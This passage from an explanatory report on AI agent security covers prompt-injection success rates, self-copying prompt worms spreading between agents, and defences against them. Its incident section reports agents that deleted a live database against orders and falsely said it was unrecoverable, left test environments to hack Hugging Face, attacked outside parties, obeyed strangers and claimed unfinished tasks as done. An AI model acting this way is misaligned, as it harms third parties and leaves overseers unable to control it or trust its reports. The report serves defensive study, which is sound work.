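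These assumptions are generous to attackers, which makes the competition useful for comparing models but not for predicting losses. If the attackers had known less, a low attack success rate might have meant only that the details of the deployment were secret, and a real attacker could still learn them. An employee may know how the furniture maker's invoice agent works, and if the agent is an off-the-shelf product, a thief can buy a copy to practise on.

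The rates that Dziemian and colleagues report depend partly on the participants' skill, so they are not an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, as the paper claims. In an internal copy of the competition, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-Red on different scenarios. The competition also gave attackers only one turn, so it did not test attacks that build up over several exchanges.

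### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the competition. They publish results for newer ones in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, covers coding, computer use and browsing, with and without additional safeguards. For coding and computer use, the safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. For browsing, Anthropic tested "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The table gives the results with extended thinking.

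| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, in 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, in 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 of 129 scenarios | None, in 129 scenarios |

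The rows do not show which setting is safest, because the attacks differed. In the coding test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. The 0.56% therefore reflects how well old attacks carried over to Claude Opus 5, which is an easier test for the model than an attacker who adapts to it. The zero for browsing is encouraging, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a sample of 129 would have a 5% chance of including no vulnerable scenarios.

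Claude Opus 5 is much more robust than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, against which 31.5% of browser attacks succeeded without safeguards. But progress has been uneven across models. On the same test, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. Extended thinking reduced successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% of attempts in coding but increased them from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

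The card reports tool use only as part of a combined result with coding and computer use, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from 28 scenarios and measures how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts. Against Claude Opus 5 without additional safeguards, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success in one attempt and a 2.0% chance in 15. Against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, the chance was 16.5% in 15 attempts.

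OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also includes a Gray Swan result that combines the three settings. With safeguards on, an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra rate is about four times that of Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's test, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's attacks were harder to resist, although other differences between the tests may have contributed.

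In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and also uses it to test them, so GPT-6 Astra may have been unusually well prepared for these attacks.

Tests can differ on which model is safer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's internal rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6 as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The order was reversed in Anthropic's test, where the rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. OpenAI's figures come from an August update, so the versions tested may not have been identical.

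None of these rates applies to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Buyers also cannot assume that newer models are safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in both of those models before it adjusted them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

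1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For Claude Opus 5, *p* is 0.002. With 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt, so the formula predicts 38% for 15, but Anthropic measured 20.0%.

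The formula overestimates the risk because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 27 of the benchmark's 28 scenarios are completely safe and that attacks on the last one succeed 5.6% of the time. The average for a single attempt is then 0.2%, as reported. With 15 attempts, the attacker has a 58% chance of succeeding in the vulnerable scenario, or an average of 2.1% across all 28. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but this example shows how a few vulnerable scenarios could produce Anthropic's figures.

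In the computer-use test, the attacker made 2,800 attempts on Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, across 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the attack success rate was 7.5%. If those successes had been spread at random, about 9 of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one.

Repeated attempts made attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. No attack succeeded in some scenarios, even after 200 attempts, although a success would have been practically certain if the attempts had been independent.

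This offers limited reassurance to a deployer, because the average covers 28 scenarios and their agent does one particular job. In the example with one weak scenario, most deployers would face less risk than the 2.0% average, but one whose agent matched the weak scenario would face a 58% chance of a break-in after 15 attempts. Deployers could learn which group they are in only by testing their own agent with its own tools and data.

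Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often, so a success rate based on early attempts can be too low. Chance also matters, because a model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, but not always. An attack that fails once may therefore succeed if the attacker sends it again.

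### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose a company's agents read a million outside messages a day and one in 10,000 contains an injection. If 0.2% of those 100 daily attacks succeeded, the company would face about 73 successful attacks a year. The real number could be much lower, because most criminals know less about their targets than red-teamers do. It could also be higher if criminals adapt their attacks to the company.

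If the attempts are not independent, the average is still 73, but the successes can cluster. If all 100 of one day's injections are copies of a text that does not work, the company loses nothing. If they are copies of one that works half the time, about 50 succeed. Months without an incident are therefore weak evidence that the agents are safe.

The same injected text can also reach other companies. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, even if the attacker chose no target. Each company's losses then depend on how it has limited what a hijacked agent can do.

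## Experiments with many connected agents

The tests of attacks on single agents ended once the agent did what the attacker wanted. Researchers have also studied groups of agents to see whether an attack spreads from one to the next and whether agents with similar models make the same mistakes. Some researchers run a live language model for every agent. Others measure how a model behaves and then simulate a large population of agents that behave the same way, which takes less computation but leaves out any behavior they did not measure.

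### Instructions that copy themselves

A computer worm is software that copies itself from one machine to the next. Morris II, which Cohen and others presented in 2024, is a worm written as a text instruction. It targets email assistants that look up old messages before drafting a reply. When an assistant retrieves a message containing the malicious instruction, it copies the instruction into its reply, which carries it to the next person's mailbox. The original attack ran on ChatGPT. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated it on Falcon3, a newer open model, and found that it still worked.

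In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) ran teams of live agents on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an outside document, and the others worked on its output in turn. In attacks such as scams, an instruction that told each agent to pass it on succeeded 14% more often with GPT-4o, and 209% more often with GPT-3.5, than one that did not. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the instruction, but once infected, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the harmful task more reliably.

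Lee and Tiwari also placed 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where they talked in random pairs. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. When the malicious instruction inflated its own importance rating, it spread from one agent to the whole town in about 5 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50. Without the inflated rating, the infection soon died out.

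In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents, all based on the open model LLaVA-1.5. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair chose an image from its memory and asked the other about it. The researchers altered one image so that agents would keep choosing it and behave harmfully when they saw it. They planted it in one agent's memory, and it reached almost all of the million agents within 27 to 31 rounds.

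Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a questioner passes it to its partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The share changes at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term is halved because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ; otherwise, the share of infected agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. The point β = 2γ is the epidemic threshold for a population that mixes at random. If carriers pass the image on 80% of the time and lose it 10% of the time, 75% of agents end up carrying it. If they lose it 40% of the time, it disappears. The threshold may also explain the result in the town, where an instruction that agents soon stopped retrieving behaved like an infection with a fast recovery.

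Above the threshold, a network's size offers little protection. Gu and colleagues calculate that, if transmission is certain and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. But all their agents ran the same model, so the same image worked on all of them, and any agent could interact with any other.

### Worms in working agent software

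The 2024 experiments used simple agents built for the purpose. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an infection could spread between agents running on OpenClaw, a free program for personal agents with more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent keeps its notes and instructions in files, reloads them when it restarts, and exchanges messages with people and other agents in shared channels. The researchers counted a trial as successful only if the receiving agent stored the malicious instruction, carried out its harmful task after a restart, and passed the instruction on.

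This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials with live models, ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. The rate was 82% when the infected agent recommended a malicious add-on, 55% when it sent the instruction directly and 51% when it shared a web page. Zhang and colleagues also started 90 chains and followed each for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops with add-ons and 4.1 with web pages, because every agent received an identical copy. When each agent had to write out the instruction itself, the wording grew vaguer and the chains averaged 3.0 hops. GPT-3.5 lost facts in a similar way when it repeatedly rewrote news articles.

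Zhang and colleagues also use an epidemic formula to project that such a worm could infect at least 95% of 40,000 agents. They assume that each infected agent meets five peers per cycle, that the population mixes evenly and that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. An infection then lasts 20 cycles on average, so a success rate just above 1% per meeting would let the worm persist. If owners clean 50% per cycle, the projected share falls to between 37% and 58%. Real agents probably keep meeting many of the same peers, which would slow the spread further.

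Running agents on different software does not necessarily stop a worm from spreading between them. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three agent frameworks with models including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An instruction passed through three agents in each framework, and along a chain that crossed between frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message. They leave detailed measurements to a later version of the paper, so their result shows that such chains are possible but not how often they would form. Zhang and colleagues adapted their worm to a second framework, Hermes Agent, where it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% by a similar route on OpenClaw. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of prompt-based malware, describes another worm, AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

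None of these tests used the models that best resist prompt injection. At the 0.2% success rate that Anthropic measured for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5, an infected agent would have to reach 500 others before *R*, the average number of further infections each infected agent causes, rose to 1. But in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) use rates from another benchmark, LivePI, and calculate that a channel read by ten agents would be enough for an outbreak, even with the most resistant leading model in that benchmark. Forecasts of how far a worm would spread therefore depend heavily on which attack test the success rate comes from.

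Some attacks do not spread at all. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tested a group chat of three agents running on a small, old model. One agent revealed a secret, but the other two did not repeat it.

In another kind of worm, the agent is the attacker instead of the victim. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program in which a language model examines a machine, chooses an attack and installs a new copy of the program there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports 15 runs of the worm, each a week long, on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. Patching, segmentation and revoking stolen credentials would still stop it, but restricting what a company's own agents may read would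 not, because the worm attacks machines directly.

### Barriers and cures

Zhang and colleagues tested whether OpenClaw's built-in controls could stop their worm, using four of the five models.

| Control | Agent stored the instruction | Harmful task ran | Agent passed the instruction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Only harmless commands allowed | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

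Restricting commands prevented the harmful task, but infected agents could still spread the infection. The sandbox stopped the spread because it discarded changes to the agent's files at the end of each session. Warnings in the agent's instructions were much less effective, and even the most specific ones only reduced successful infections from 65% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 configuration files that owners had used and published, and none turned the sandbox on. Owners who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result suggests that a control is of little use if it is off by default.

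Zha and Wang's defence tracks which files contain text from outsiders. An agent cannot reload such a file while it can take risky actions. After reading an outsider's text directly, it loses that ability until another component clears it. Zha and Wang prove that this stops any worm that spreads through stored text, if the tracking is complete. The defence blocked every attack chain they tried on one framework. They report that ordinary tasks continued, but an agent that cannot send anything after reading a stranger's email will have difficulty replying to emails. The designs with formal guarantees have the same drawback.

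Other defences reduce the risk but do not guarantee protection. Lee and Tiwari labelled messages that came from other agents. The labels did little alone but worked well with existing safeguards. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's design cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

A cure can also spread the way an infection does. In *Cowpox* (2025), special agents replace a suspicious image with a harmless one that other agents prefer to retrieve, and this image then passes from agent to agent. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) explains that such a cure works if it passes to infected agents more readily than the infection passes to healthy ones. But cured agents all keep retrieving the same image and lose their variety, so the paper proposes repairing each agent separately. A faulty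 shared cure could also cause failures in many agents.

### How the pattern of links matters

According to the epidemic threshold, hubs and additional links both make an infection more likely to last. Passaro and colleagues found that hubs had a similar effect on shared conventions, but that additional links often had the opposite effect. In their experiment, pairs of agents tried to choose the same word from two options, and each agent based its choice on its last five encounters. The researchers simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents using choice probabilities that an earlier study had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, rather than running the models live. In populations of 10,000, they also added stubborn agents that always used the less common word and measured how many it took to overturn the convention.

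The attack needed the fewest stubborn agents when they were placed at hubs, where 3% was enough, compared with 16% at random positions and 35% at the least connected positions. But conventions were often harder to overturn when agents had more links. With GPT-4o's probabilities, overturning the population's preferred word took 16.6% of agents when everyone could meet everyone, and 12.2% when each agent had only four neighbours. With Phi-4's, the figures were 28.8% and 12.8%. With Llama's, they were 23.7% and 30.7%, so more links made the word easier to overturn.

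In the epidemic model, the fully connected population would be much more vulnerable. The threshold is 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's map. λ₁ is 9,999 for the fully connected population and 4 for the network in which each agent has four neighbours. The results probably differ because one contact can pass on an infection, whereas an agent usually abandons a convention only after several encounters with the alternative. A stubborn agent with four neighbours meets each of them repeatedly, but in a fully connected population it rarely meets the same agent twice. A malicious instruction that works on first reading should therefore spread like an infection, while a false claim that agents check against what their peers say should spread more like a convention.

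How agents are linked also determines whether anyone corrects a mistake. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) put faulty agents into small teams that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Hierarchical teams coped best, ahead of chains and flat groups without a leader. A leader that corrects errors speeds up recovery, even though it is also a hub, which is a weakness under the epidemic formula. However, each team used its own software and role descriptions, which may explain part of the difference in results. Restricting what agents see can also help. In Lee and Tiwari's teams, attacks succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages.

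### Detecting a cascade as it forms

In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) monitor how agents influence each other while they work. After every turn, their software estimates how well each agent's activity predicts what each of the others does next, through messages, shared memory, tools and task execution. These estimates form a matrix like the map of links in the epidemic model, but its entries change over time.

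The software tracks the matrix's two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. It treats a growing total and a narrowing gap between the two values as a sign that separate streams of influence are reinforcing each other. It raises an alarm if other signs confirm this, such as influence spreading from messages into memory and tools. Ordinary teamwork can also intensify, but usually without narrowing the gap.

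Venkatesh and colleagues tested 727 scenarios on each of four agent frameworks, mainly with GPT-5.4. On the AutoGen framework, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of attacks and raised false alarms in 5% of harmless runs. The best other method that also works during a run detected 64.5%, and a language model that read the complete record afterwards detected 71.3%. The results for the LLM Debate framework are less clear, because the paper reports 84.2% detection in one comparison but no more than 76.1% for any single type of attack.

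A 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem in everyday use. If one run in 1,000 contained a cascade, a company would get about 58 false alarms for every real one. It could still use the alarm to trigger a minor step, such as a second check, but not to shut down its agents.

Unlike the epidemic threshold, CASPIAN uses no recovery rate and checks only for a change in progress. Its singular values also suit one-way links better than the eigenvalue in the threshold formula. Suppose the furniture maker's invoice agent feeds its forecasting agent, which feeds its purchasing agent, and nothing flows back. The largest eigenvalue of this map is zero, so the threshold formula rules out a lasting epidemic. This is correct, because nothing can reinfect the first agent once it is clean. But one bad instruction could still pass through all three agents and cause a wrong order. The largest singular value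 is 1, so a monitor based on singular values could detect the influence moving down the chain.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The 60% rate of shared wrong answers that Reid and colleagues cite comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions. The study left out questions that both models had answered correctly, because accurate models agree on those. On a question with four options, random choices among the three wrong answers would match only 33% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer, which even models with nothing in common could choose.

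Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for the same pattern in decisions. Seven models traded an imaginary asset in 64 scenarios that varied the gap between its price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. The researchers removed the part of each decision that the price gap explained and measured the average correlation, ρ, between the remainders. If the remainder has variance σ² for each of *N* agents, the variance of their average is

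(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so averaging even a very large number of these agents would leave about as much noise as averaging two independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite a similar finding, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Ross and colleagues found that pairs of models with higher general test scores were more correlated, while having the same developer made no significant difference. Buying models from several suppliers might therefore protect less than it seems to. However, the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The remainders also include reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, and two good models may agree on those because both are right.

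### Simulated markets

Agreement between agents does harm mainly when the shared view is wrong. Ross and colleagues tested this by putting live models into a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. All the agents in a given market ran on the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the agents had accurate information, replacing more of the random traders with agents made the price follow the true value more closely.

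In further runs, every agent also received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. In markets with no random traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini. With neutral comments, the figure was 100% for all three models.

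The most capable model did worst, as the paper's title suggests, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may simply have been better at following instructions. Each market used only one model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would have done better.

Wang and Saxena measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted to news, then used those decisions to simulate a market. All three models sold their entire holding after one fake headline. With 400 such agents, the headline crashed the market in every run. Even without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline, so a circuit breaker designed for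 today's markets may be badly set for agents that all sell at once. Automatic halts and firm loss limits, both enforced by software outside the model, did prevent the headline crash and the deeper sell-off.

### Six agents among people

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, storage and virtual machines, and connected them to people through the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them fail.

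The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and wasted computing resources in endless loops. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. Several agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not, which is especially dangerous in a network because other agents may act on the report. Some attacks failed, however, and in one case agents coordinated their response to a suspicious request, so the links that spread an attack can also carry warnings.

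These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose what to try and which cases to describe. People started most of the agents' actions. Scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, and someone had to notice and restart them. More reliable software might have let the agents do more useful work, but it might also have let mistakes spread faster.

Open networks are much larger and more varied than any of these test networks. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, while the longest chains in the OpenClaw tests had five hops. Such short chains cannot show whether an infection would reach a hub, return after a clean-up or change as attackers responded to new defences. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents on one physical machine, without the ordinary conversation that might obscure a malicious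 message, and they expect real infections to spread more slowly. Differences in software and settings could slow them further, but the worm tests covered only a few frameworks, mostly with default settings.

An owner who notices strange messages can disconnect the agent and warn others, which raises the recovery rate. But an owner who only restarts the agent may run the malicious instruction again, since the instruction survived five restarts in all 90 of Zhang and colleagues' persistence tests. The simulations don't include owners who learn, panic or hide an infection, so their recovery rates are assumptions. Only real incidents can show how quickly people notice an infected agent and what they do about it.

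## Incidents involving deployed agents

Most of the incidents described here depended on familiar security failures, such as a stolen publishing token, a control panel without a password or an account with too many permissions. Unlike the OpenClaw experiments, none involved a worm spreading from agent to agent, but in several cases the damage still passed from one organisation to another.

### A coding tool that installed another agent

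Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public store of software packages. Its maintainers used another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports from the public. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a malicious report could hijack the sorting agent and give an attacker a way to get the credentials Cline used to publish its software. He told the maintainers on 1 January 2026, got no answer, and published his findings on 9 February. The maintainers then quickly fixed the weakness but failed to revoke one of the exposed credentials.

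On 17 February, an attacker used a stolen token to publish a new version of Cline. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that this version silently installed OpenClaw on developers' computers and that the maintainers found no other changes. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in the about eight hours it was available. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the direct harm was small, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute software that stole passwords.

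Under least privilege, an agent that reads strangers' bug reports would have had no access to anything leading to the publishing credentials. A short-lived token would probably have expired before 17 February. The developers who installed the bad version did nothing unusual in trusting an update from a supplier they already used, and only a delay or a check before installing new versions would have protected them.

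### Agents left open to the internet

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln found hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, that anyone on the internet could reach. Eight of those he examined by hand had no login, so a visitor could read the owner's stored keys and private conversations and run commands on the owner's machine. O'Reilly was looking for weaknesses, not stealing data, but nobody knows whether a thief had found the same panels earlier, partly because owners who had not set a password were probably not reading their logs.

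In larger scans that followed, Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, and the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard counted more than 40,000 in February. Both counts include installations that responded to a scan but required a token before a visitor could do anything, and there were many of these. The two companies used different methods, so the higher figure does not show that the number doubled within weeks.

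The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. In July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the open internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools to visitors who had not logged in. Knostic did not test whether those visitors could also use the tools, but a server that lists its tools to strangers has probably had little attention from anyone responsible for security.

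Evidence on how companies configure agents inside their own networks comes mainly from surveys, because scans cannot detect it. In 2025, SailPoint, which sells access-control software, commissioned a survey of 353 IT professionals about agents at their companies. Eighty per cent said that agents had taken unintended actions, and 23% said that somebody had tricked an agent into revealing access credentials. An "unintended action" could be anything from opening the wrong file to leaking customer data, so the 80% figure is a poor measure of harm. The 23% figure is more specific and more worrying, although respondents may have counted tests by their own staff.

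### Damage without an attacker

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, spent part of July 2025 building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,100 companies. Lemkin found out the same day, when he questioned the agent. It told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

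The instruction not to change anything was only text in a prompt. The agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database, and no software required Lemkin's approval first. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use during development from the live ones. Lemkin recovered the data through a rollback, but he might never have tried it if he had believed the agent's claim that it would not work.

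On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet (AISI, 2026). Investigators catalogued 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), the actions included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which could have harmed every user of that project.

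The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It had not isolated the agents, which had a hacking task and access to the live internet. Monitoring of outgoing traffic worked, but only after some agents had acted.

Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations about unsanctioned actions by agents. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as limiting agents' access, monitoring what they do and keeping the ability to shut them down.

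### The compromise of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Late that evening, they obtained a credential with administrator rights over several clusters (groups of machines managed together). The credential belonged to a shared connector that had these rights only because it was misconfigured, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). By the end of the weekend, the agents had also reached a private network of 181 devices and gained permission to change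 source code.

Hugging Face's monitoring software detected signs of the attack, but the alert's priority was too low to page anyone in time. Staff cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, two days after the agents had entered. The company then revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

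The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much less harm than their access would have allowed. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but not whose agents were responsible. Its technical report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gave a fuller account. A summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and operational records of search queries. The company found no unauthorised changes to its source code.

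Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. This was partly luck, because an intruder that wanted to destroy data would have had the same permissions and could have run the commands for real.

Exposed credentials also helped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another for storage, and only read the other two. One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The customer had left a service open to the internet, so the agents did not have to break into Modal itself to use it as a base for attacking another organisation.

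OpenAI took longer to understand the incident than Hugging Face took to stop it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI. By 19 July, its staff had found evidence of the agents' activity and were revoking credentials. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to revoke some of its credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. This was eleven days after the first recorded action and a week after the last. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

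During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse records of about 17,600 actions, too many to read by hand. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the records were full of attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own hardware. It now advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident, which seems a useful addition to an incident response plan.

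### Rogue AI or poor security

Experts disagree about what the Hugging Face case shows. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agents had not gone rogue, because they did what OpenAI had asked and cheated along the way. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, says he thinks that describing the agents as acting on their own takes some of the blame off the company. People had decided to switch off some of the models' safeguards for the test.

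Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He points out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task, but does not suggest that the models had developed malicious goals. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that nobody had previously seen a language model carry out a cyber operation with so much autonomy.

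In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar calls the attack more a failure of defence than an exceptional offence. The agents used old techniques and made so much noise that a quieter human would have been harder to catch. Shea-Blymyer, who stresses the agents' autonomy, also stresses their targets' mistakes, saying of some of the outside accounts that "the front door was left open".

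Much of the argument over "rogue" is about whether the word implies malice, but the security failures are easier to establish. A correctly configured connector would have denied the agents administrator rights across several clusters, whatever their motives. OpenAI's monitoring was also weak. After the incident, OpenAI described adding a system that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions, which Stephen Casper of Harvard took to mean that the company had previously judged each step separately.

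The agents' behaviour still mattered, despite the poor security. Most of their actions failed, but they kept trying until something worked. A human intruder might have given up, or never found a badly configured connector among so many machines. Companies have tolerated mistakes like that for years because few attackers had the patience to look for them. Agents make the search easy, so the same mistakes are now more dangerous.

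The legal position is also unsettled. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its creator's control. Ilia Kolochenko, a data-protection lawyer, expects the company running the agent to be held responsible, even when another company supplied the model, and warns that suing the model supplier afterwards rarely works. If he is right, the furniture maker would have to pay for damage its invoice agent did to a supplier's systems, and would be unlikely to recover the money from the model's developer.

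### Attackers who run agents of their own

By autumn 2026, criminals were using agents to break into companies that may have had no agents of their own. Much of the official reporting concerns ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defences. A person gives it a target, and it divides the work among several agents that run on commercial models.

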